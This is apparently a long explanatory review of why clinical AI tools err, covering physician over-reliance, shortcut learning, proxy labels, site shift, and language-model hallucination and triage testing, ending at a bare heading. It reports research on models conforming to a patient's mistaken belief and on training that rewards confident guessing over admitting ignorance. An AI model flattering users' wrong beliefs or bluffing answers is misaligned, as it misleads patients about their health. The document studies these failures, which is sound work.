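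In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each first answered 16 questions on their own, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they judged that a source supported the wrong one, but in only 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it. The study did not assign sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder.

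Changing how people use a tool can prevent some of these errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received the same flawed advice, so the trial comes close to directly running the counterfactual test for human use.

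Errors of use can recur even when users can see the evidence against the tool. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat a series of 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, and the physicians saw each outcome immediately. They still gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others, and at the end they rated it as more effective in the group labelled sensitive. Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and they might do better with a real disease.

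### Cases that no reader could decide

Some errors occur because the available information does not settle the answer. Suppose 20 out of every 100 patients with the same age, blood results and vital signs go to intensive care within a day. A model that predicts "no" for all of them is wrong 20 times, and one that predicts "yes" is wrong 80 times. If patients with identical inputs have the outcome with probability q, no yes-or-no rule can have an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q for those patients. Better training can't lower this limit, although a further blood test might. Such errors will continue at a steady rate and concentrate among patients whose q is close to one half.

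Establishing that nobody could have decided a case is much harder with a real image. Screening services review the earlier mammograms of women with an interval cancer, meaning one found between two screening rounds. The Scottish readers agreed that 56 of these mammograms showed no visible lesion, even in hindsight. Mia would still have recalled 15 of the 56 women. Chance alone would account for about seven, since Mia would have recalled 13% of all women.

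The images may therefore contain signs of cancer that people cannot see. Or Mia may respond to features, such as dense tissue, that make a later cancer more likely without showing one. Results from Google's tool suggest that both happen. Kelly and colleagues report that it flagged 25% of interval cancers. In 58% of those cases it marked the exact lesion, but in 12% it did not mark the correct breast. Nobody knows how many of the 41 women whom Mia would not have recalled had a cancer that a better model could have found, and how many developed one only after the images were taken.

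### Device problems and use problems in FDA reports

Experiments can show that errors can come from a particular source, but not how often they do in ordinary care. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney looked for evidence in reports to the FDA about medical devices that use machine learning. They searched for 508 devices that earlier publications had listed as using AI and kept the reports on devices they could confirm used machine learning, which left 266 reports on 25 devices from January 2015 to October 2021. Two investigators classified each report independently and then agreed on a classification, with a third helping to settle disagreements. They assigned each event one main cause, using an existing scheme for faults in health information technology with three added categories.

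The study classed 248 of the 266 events (93%) as device problems and 18 (7%) as use problems. Patients were harmed in 10 of the use problems and 33 of the device problems, so a reported use problem was about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Data input problems contributed to 82% of all events, more than any other type of problem.

In 203 of the 218 input problems, the device captured no usable data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a machine that froze. Changing the training data would not prevent these faults, so the 93% is not the share of errors that come from training. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events.

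Training is a more plausible cause of the 25 events (9%) that the researchers attributed mainly to algorithm errors. In one, software that calculates blood flow from heart scans gave normal values for a patient who had just had a heart attack, and a second analysis gave abnormal ones. Better training might have prevented the false result, but so might a better scan, and event reports seldom contain enough information to tell which.

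The 7% is a poor estimate of how common use errors are, partly because manufacturers wrote most of the reports. The category includes the cases of five people who had a heart attack while a home ECG device reported a normal heart rhythm. One of them delayed seeking care because of the result. The device detects irregular rhythms and can't detect heart attacks, so more or better rhythm recordings in its training data would not have helped these people.

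The reports end in 2021, before most clinical language models came into use, so they offer no estimate for note-takers or chatbots. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* later counted 489 adverse events for 36 AI devices, including 458 malfunctions. But the label "malfunction", like "device problem", doesn't show where an error came from. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that many reported malfunctions of one glucose monitor resulted from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

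### Origin and recurrence together

Errors from training and errors from elsewhere can each be isolated or recurring, as four invented examples show. An error is "recurring" if the hospital should expect it in other patients. The hospital then has to look for those patients wherever the error came from, but retraining helps only with the errors in the top row.

| | Recurring | Not recurring |
|---|---|---|
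| From training | The X-ray tool scores bedside films too low because its training data contained few of them. | The tool misses a collapsed lung in a patient with a very rare chest implant, because the only training film with that implant had the wrong label. The hospital never sees another such patient. |
| Not from training | The hospital's software crops every bedside film and cuts off the area that shows the air. | A nurse places the ECG electrodes too high on one occasion, and the AI overestimates that patient's risk of atrial fibrillation. |

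## Training limits in image and prediction models

Research published since 2018 describes at least five ways that training produces recurring errors. One is a shortage of bedside X-rays, but several of the others persist however many X-rays the developer collects. These faults produce different patterns of errors in a hospital's results, so the pattern can point to a cause even when nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

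### Subgroups hidden inside a label

In training, the single label "collapsed lung" covers chest X-rays that look quite different. Some show a wide band of air around the lung, some show a thin rim, and many are of patients who already have a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A model can reach a low total error in training by doing very well on a large, easy group and badly on a small, difficult one. It will also get a good overall result on a test with the same mix, because most of the test X-rays come from the large group.

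*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were on films without a chest drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible for every collapsed lung in the test set. The model's area under the curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

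About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, which means that a doctor had already found and treated them. The model was therefore at its best with patients who no longer needed it, and its overall AUC of 0.87 gave no sign of the weakness. If two groups share the same comparison films, their combined AUC is the average of their separate AUCs, weighted by size, so a group that makes up a fifth of the cases counts for only a fifth of the result. (That average would be 0.91 here, so the published figures probably rest on slightly different sets of films.)

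A model that has learned to use drains as a sign of a collapsed lung may also give a lower score to a film without one. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 films. Of these, 500 show a collapsed lung, and 400 of the 500 also show a drain, as do 100 of the other 9,500. The lung has then collapsed on 80% of the films with a drain but on only about 1% of those without. Suppose too that a faint line at the edge of the lung multiplies the odds of a collapse by 20. For a film with the line but no drain, a model that uses only the line would give a score of about 0.51, just above a threshold of 0.50. A model that also uses the missing drain would give about 0.18, because it starts from much lower odds. Using the drain lowers the total penalty in training, but it makes the model miss a collapsed lung that has not been treated.

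Models can fail on subgroups without any such clue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures but roughly seven of the twelve that the model missed.

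When a model fails on a hidden subgroup, the cases it misses in a hospital's own data are concentrated among patients whom the label does not distinguish from others, while overall accuracy stays high and steady. A model that relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung will also tend to raise false alarms on X-rays that show a drain but no collapse. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that model scores in two public collections were higher for X-rays with drains, among both men and women, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

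Other follow-up studies had similar results. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell on both of those collections after excluding films with drains. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used a separately trained model to find the drains automatically and closely reproduced the original result.

Many newer imaging tools build on foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine images with text, including general-purpose and medically adapted ones, and found that good average accuracy could hide failure on particular findings. The ChestX-ray14 labels came from written reports, and some "positive" films were taken after treatment, so the researchers replicated their main result on films in which a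 radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They compared whole findings rather than visual subtypes of one finding, so the result does not show whether these models also rely on drains.

### Shortcuts

A chest drain is medically related to a collapsed lung. A model will also learn to use features with no medical connection to the label, because the training penalty depends only on whether the model's score matches the label.

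DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models that look for COVID-19 on chest films. Early in the pandemic, many developers took films of infected patients from one source and films of uninfected patients from another. The researchers built a similar training set, with 408 positive films from a public repository that had gathered them from scientific articles and websites, and negative films from ChestX-ray14. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly, including the style of the small letter that marks the patient's left or right side.

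The models did well on new films from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models did not transfer any better. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs do not fully explain it.

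The researchers tested the side markers directly by swapping them between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. A marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative films lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds, apparently because the two sources of films had positioned their patients differently.

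A shortcut usually becomes apparent when the tool moves to a hospital where the irrelevant feature is no longer associated with the disease. Accuracy drops, and the tool raises false alarms when the feature is present and misses cases when it is absent. But some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that their type of model could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in X-rays from both datasets. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at two hospitals, a model that partly detects men will look accurate at both. Good results at a second hospital therefore can't rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

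Shortcuts can be spread across the whole image, so covering up the letters would not have been enough. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that a film's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts for COVID-19. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that a systematic review of models that detect COVID-19 on chest films and CT scans found none of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods and biases.

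Developers have since tried to change what the models learn. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, an August 2026 paper, describes one method that adjusts statistically for confounding features and another that uses recordings of where radiologists look on a film. The paper still describes models' use of wrong cues as a major concern for medical imaging.

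### A label that stands for the wrong thing

Sometimes the records do not contain what the developer wants to predict, so the developer trains the model on something close to it. Training then works as intended and produces a model that predicts the substitute well.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance records show spending but not need, so the manufacturer trained the tool to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. At the same level of illness, Black patients had costs averaging $1,801 less per year than White patients, partly because they faced more barriers to care. An accurate cost forecast therefore understated how ill Black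 patients were.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Among patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally ill patients had been equally likely to be selected, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the automatically enrolled group instead of 17.7%. The tool did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data could not have prevented the error.

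The tool worked well for both groups when judged by its own label, cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Staff can find the errors that a wrong label causes only by checking predictions against a different measure of what the tool is for. A hospital could therefore compare subgroups carefully on cost and still find no problem.

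The researchers also came close to running the counterfactual test for a training error. They trained new models using the same kind of inputs and the same method, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

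Doctors made the final decisions about most enrolments but corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

Recent evaluations still depend on substitute labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They counted patients as having sepsis only if their organ function had worsened and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would therefore count as not having it, and the tool's failure to raise an alert would count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is hard to avoid because doctors can't review the records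 of all 227,091 hospital encounters in the study by hand.

### Equally accurate models that differ on new patients

Even with a sound label, the training data may not determine which model comes out. Suppose a model scores a film using a line at the edge of the lung (L) and a drain (D), each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aL + bD − 2)))

Training sets the weights a and b. If every training film shows either both features or neither, only the sum a + b affects the penalty. A model with a = 4 and b = 0 and one with a = 1 and b = 3 then both give 0.88 to films with both features and 0.12 to films with neither. If a new patient's film shows the line but no drain, the model that uses only the line gives it 0.88, while the one that relies mostly on the drain gives it 0.27. Which model the developer gets can depend on the random starting weights.

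D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from cases in which a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training data, as the side markers did for COVID-19. Retraining should reproduce much the same fault in those cases, but may lead to different faults if the process is underspecified.

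Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye damage from diabetes, varying only the random starting weights in the final stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training than on 3,712 standard test images. The smaller sample alone was unlikely to explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). In a similar experiment with ten skin-disease models, accuracy on one skin type varied between copies more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

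Another experiment used the records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen models achieved nearly the same accuracy on the standard test. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the models differed more from one another, although these changes should matter little to a model that relies on the patient's physiology. In two models that differed only in their random starting values, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients, or different times in a patient's stay, than those that changed in the other.

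An error caused by underspecification repeats when staff rerun the same model, but retraining may change which patients it affects. After an update, a hospital might find that the tool's overall accuracy is unchanged but that it misses a different type of case. Two hospitals using separately trained versions of the same product may therefore see different errors.

The variation in these experiments arose mainly in fine-tuning, the step that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Developers of foundation models rely on the same step, so a good result for one fine-tuned version may not hold for the next. Developers can sometimes remove an unwanted cue without making the model less accurate. A kidney model trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on the standard test.

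### Distribution shift between sites and over time

A model can also fail because its new patients differ from the patients in its training data. The disease may be rarer, a harder form of it may be more common, or staff may order tests at different times. A difference in frequency alone changes what an alert means. If a share π of patients have the disease, the proportion of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is:

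sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

If a tool has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 40% of its alerts are correct when 10% of patients have the disease, but only 11% are correct when 2% have it.

The best-known case is a sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In a 2021 study led by Andrew Wong, the model had an AUC of 0.63. It caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests.

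Distribution shift was probably not the only cause. Wong and colleagues list poor transfer between hospitals as one possible reason, along with outcome labels that did not follow clinical criteria and the use of antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order often means a clinician already suspects an infection, so, like the chest drain, it can make the model look best on patients staff have already recognised.

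In 2022, Epic released a second version, which is a different type of model and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned the new one. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. The results still varied a good deal:

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Positive predictive value at that score |
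|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A threshold of 37 would have caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. Part of the variation in positive predictive value comes from how common sepsis is at each site. If Michigan had kept its sensitivity and specificity but had Oregon's higher rate of sepsis, its positive predictive value would have been about 19% instead of 13%, which would have closed roughly half of the gap with Oregon.

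The type of sepsis probably also matters. The model did better at the two health systems where more cases began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that it performs worse on sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. If so, some of the difference between hospitals comes from their different mixes of these cases, though four health systems are too few to confirm this. The published figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. At Michigan, the researchers excluded 30.1% of the encounters with sepsis because patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one.

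A shift between sites usually appears as different error rates at hospitals using nominally the same product. A shift over time can appear as a jump on a particular date, as when the software upgrade changed Mia's recall rate, or as a gradual drift. The tool itself can cause drift. If sepsis alerts lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, more patients will meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alerts will seem more accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

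An improved version helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version for real-time prediction, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Whether more and broader data removes these errors

More training data may correct only some of these faults. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it can correct a bias in the data, but a fault in an algorithm's assumptions calls for an audit. Even this is a little too hopeful, because the correction also depends on which data the developer adds. These limits apply to the argument that many of these examples are old and that models trained on more patients from more places will not have such faults.

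The argument for broader training data is strongest for distribution shift between hospitals. A model can learn from a new hospital's patient data how the disease looks there, and the second Epic model did better after local fine-tuning. But Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method. None of the four health systems tested a version without fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much the local data contributed. The model's AUC still varied by 0.10 between sites. Broader data also can't cover future changes in scanner software or treatment guidelines.

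More varied data reduces underspecification more than extra data of the same kind. A million more films with both the line and the drain, or neither, would leave a and b undetermined, while a modest number with the line alone would largely determine them. The experiments fit this reasoning. The kidney models disagreed despite records from more than 700,000 patients. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a large image model pretrained on far more pictures than the standard models. On average, two copies disagreed on about 9% of ordinary test photographs but on 25% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. BiT was much more accurate overall than the smaller model, so the extra scale helped, but it did not make the copies interchangeable.

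Whether more training data helps a hidden subgroup depends on why the model does badly on it. If a model does badly on cervical hip fractures because they are rare, collecting more of them should help, but doubling the data set without changing its mix leaves them just as small a share of it. Models can also do badly on common subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that sorts bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for films with metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for films with degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Signs of joint disease can be subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of those films as abnormal. Adding more films with labels of the same quality would train the model to miss the same disease.

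Training on data from more sources can even give a model a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a 2018 study, trained a model on chest films from two hospital systems, one of which had far more pneumonia than the other. The model's AUC was 0.931 on a combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each system separately. It had probably learned to tell the hospitals apart and to give higher scores to films from the one with more pneumonia. Scoring films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on positive and negative films from the same Spanish region, which also did poorly on films from elsewhere. To prevent this, developers need healthy and ill patients from every source, preferably in similar proportions.

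More data does not correct the bias caused by a wrong label. Trained on ten times as many patients, the care-management tool would have forecast costs more precisely but still underestimated the needs of Black patients. The manufacturer found the bias in its national records of 3.7 million people and removed most of it by changing the label on the data it already had.

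## Training limits in language models

Language models learn from far more material than X-ray models do, but they still make false statements, and they would make some even if every sentence in the training text were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for this, which also explains why an error that comes from training can look random each time it occurs.

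### Facts that the training text mentions only once

A language model can infer some facts from patterns in its training text. The generic names of apixaban and its close relatives all end in "-xaban", so a model can classify one of them correctly even if the name rarely appeared in that text. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so if it never appears in the training text, any date the model produces has about 1 chance in 365 of being right.

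A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often such gaps will come up. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training text contains a very large number of birthday statements, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthday the text never gave. Pre-training teaches the base model to imitate text that states dates for such people, so the model states dates for them too, and almost all of these are wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays.

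Their theorem gives the floor more exactly. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text, and ordinary pre-training tends to make it small. If s = 0.20, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. If N is 1 million instead, the third term grows to 0.118 and the floor falls to about 8%.

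The theorem makes the strong assumption that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. It also makes strong assumptions about the training text and its users: the text contains no errors and words each fact in only one way, and users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text, or a mismatch between the text and the questions, to raise the error rate further. The randomness assumption matters more in medicine, because much of pharmacology follows patterns, and the lower bound on errors does not apply to those facts. An earlier form of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), implied that models should get different types of fact wrong at different rates.

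The floor on errors also applies only to base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to any question they don't cover and never state a falsehood. Post-training could make a model more likely to admit ignorance, but developers compete on benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than admitting ignorance earns.

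Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions should state a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answered, so it would do better to abstain.

### A steady rate of changing falsehoods

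Training can determine how often a model makes false statements, and on which topics, while the content of each false statement remains arbitrary. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A false statement that changes arbitrarily when someone asks again is called a confabulation, and repeating the question can often expose it.

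A model that guesses a person's birthday at random will be wrong on nearly every run, but it will give the same wrong date twice in a row only about once in 365 times. Its error counts as repeatable if staff record only "wrong birthday", but usually not if they record the date it gave, such as "3 July".

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example from tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Some of the patients took Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. In one patient's review, the model implied that the product contained clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. It treated the product as a calcium channel blocker in another review and as an opioid in a third.

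All three of these errors concern the contents of one product, but staff who filed them as separate drug mix-ups would see them as isolated. The brand may be rare in the training text, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, but the study does not show that it is. Some falsehoods also stay the same from run to run, so a rerun will not expose them. A model may copy a misconception every time if the training text repeats it often enough.

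### Agreement with a patient's mistaken belief

Patients often describe their symptoms with a diagnosis already in mind. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (June 2026), Zuo, Wan and Wang measured how this affects a model's answers. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with GPT-4o mini playing the patient. In standard consultations, the simulated patient described the case evenly. In biased ones, the patient firmly believed a plausible wrong answer, chosen from the three available, and stressed whatever seemed to support it while playing down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of the four options.

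All six models did worse with the biased patient, by about 7 to 39 percentage points, and the smaller models generally lost more. The six were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three Google Gemini 1.5 models.

More than a third of the models' errors matched the patient's belief, which Zuo and colleagues interpret as conformity rather than random error. That figure alone is weak evidence because each question had three wrong options, so errors spread evenly among them would match the patient's belief a third of the time. The fall in accuracy is more convincing because the researchers used the same cases and meant to change only the emphasis.

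Neither lower temperatures nor three kinds of cautionary prompt reliably prevented the loss. Zuo and colleagues had more success when they gave the finished conversation to o1-mini, a 2024 model built for step-by-step reasoning, and let it choose the answer. This raised accuracy in biased consultations by about 10 to 39 points for most models, which means many of the conversations still contained enough information to find the right answer. It is less clear whether splitting the work between two models itself helped, since o1-mini may simply be better at exam questions.

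Post-training is a plausible cause of this agreement. If the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, training the model towards preferred answers will also reward agreement. The experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this. It also used an unusually stubborn patient, and real patients may influence a model less.

### Dependence on the form of the question

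High exam scores can also depend on the familiar form of the questions. Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment, which Normand and colleagues summarise, by changing licensing-exam questions so that the correct option became "none of the above". A model that works out the diagnosis and doesn't find it listed should choose that option, but scores dropped sharply, for example from 85% to 60%. In that example, at least 25 of every 85 originally correct answers, or 29%, had depended on the familiar form of the question.

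Bedi and colleagues' result suggests that models partly recognise answers instead of reasoning to them. But a model would also lose marks if it had learned to avoid "none of the above", which is seldom the right answer in an exam. In both cases, the model has learned something about exams that doesn't help with patients.

The form of the answer can matter just as much. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five models on an asthma attack that called for emergency care. Each model was given the case 25 times with an instruction to reply with a letter from A to D, and 25 times free to answer in words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 lettered replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when answering in words. Claude Sonnet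 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both forms.

Rerunning the question with lettered answers on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have made the model's error look completely stable. But the error disappeared when the researchers changed the form of the reply, so a patient who typed the same symptoms into a chat window might never have encountered it.

### Irrelevant details and the ChatGPT Health study

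In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days, when it ran on GPT-5 mini, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had made a misleading remark, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

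Misleading remarks clearly affected the advice when doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one. However, 30 of the 32 shifted responses were still within the acceptable range, and the remarks had no significant effect when only one level was correct.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than White patients. In one vignette about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the tool under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter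 of the time.

The most consistent effect involved a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none after the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The banner is part of the platform, and separate safety software may control it, so this failure may not come from the language model's training.

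Media coverage focused on emergencies. In 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All 64 responses were about asthma or ketoacidosis. The tool under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses, but in none of another 128 responses on stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta. Measured against the doctors' answers, the error is systematic and concentrated in asthma, so 52% poorly describes the tool's performance on any one condition.

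The tool's explanations often mentioned the warning sign and then discounted it. In one asthma case, the tool noted that carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor ventilation, but added that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few of the most and least urgent cases, but their experiment did not test this.

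### How much the test itself contributed

Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their preprint in reply to the ChatGPT Health study. They ran all 60 original vignettes, without the misleading remarks or obstacles to care, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage varied widely:

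| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Two language models graded the free-text answers by reducing each one to a single letter. They put every answer that counted as under-triage in the "24 to 48 hours" category, but many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, or to check blood sugar immediately and go to the emergency department if it was high. About 60% of all free-text answers to the rewritten cases made urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

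The answer key is also open to dispute. A physician who audited a sample of the responses disagreed that the asthma patient had to go straight to the emergency department. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged the symptoms-only version of that case in 8 of 12 responses, and ChatGPT Health had done so in 15 of 16. The models may share an error, or their advice may be defensible but not match the answer key.

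In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. They have also dropped the claim, made in an earlier version of the preprint, that natural conversation generally rescues the models' performance. Their results make 52% unreliable as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in ordinary use, but they don't show that its advice is safe.

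### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

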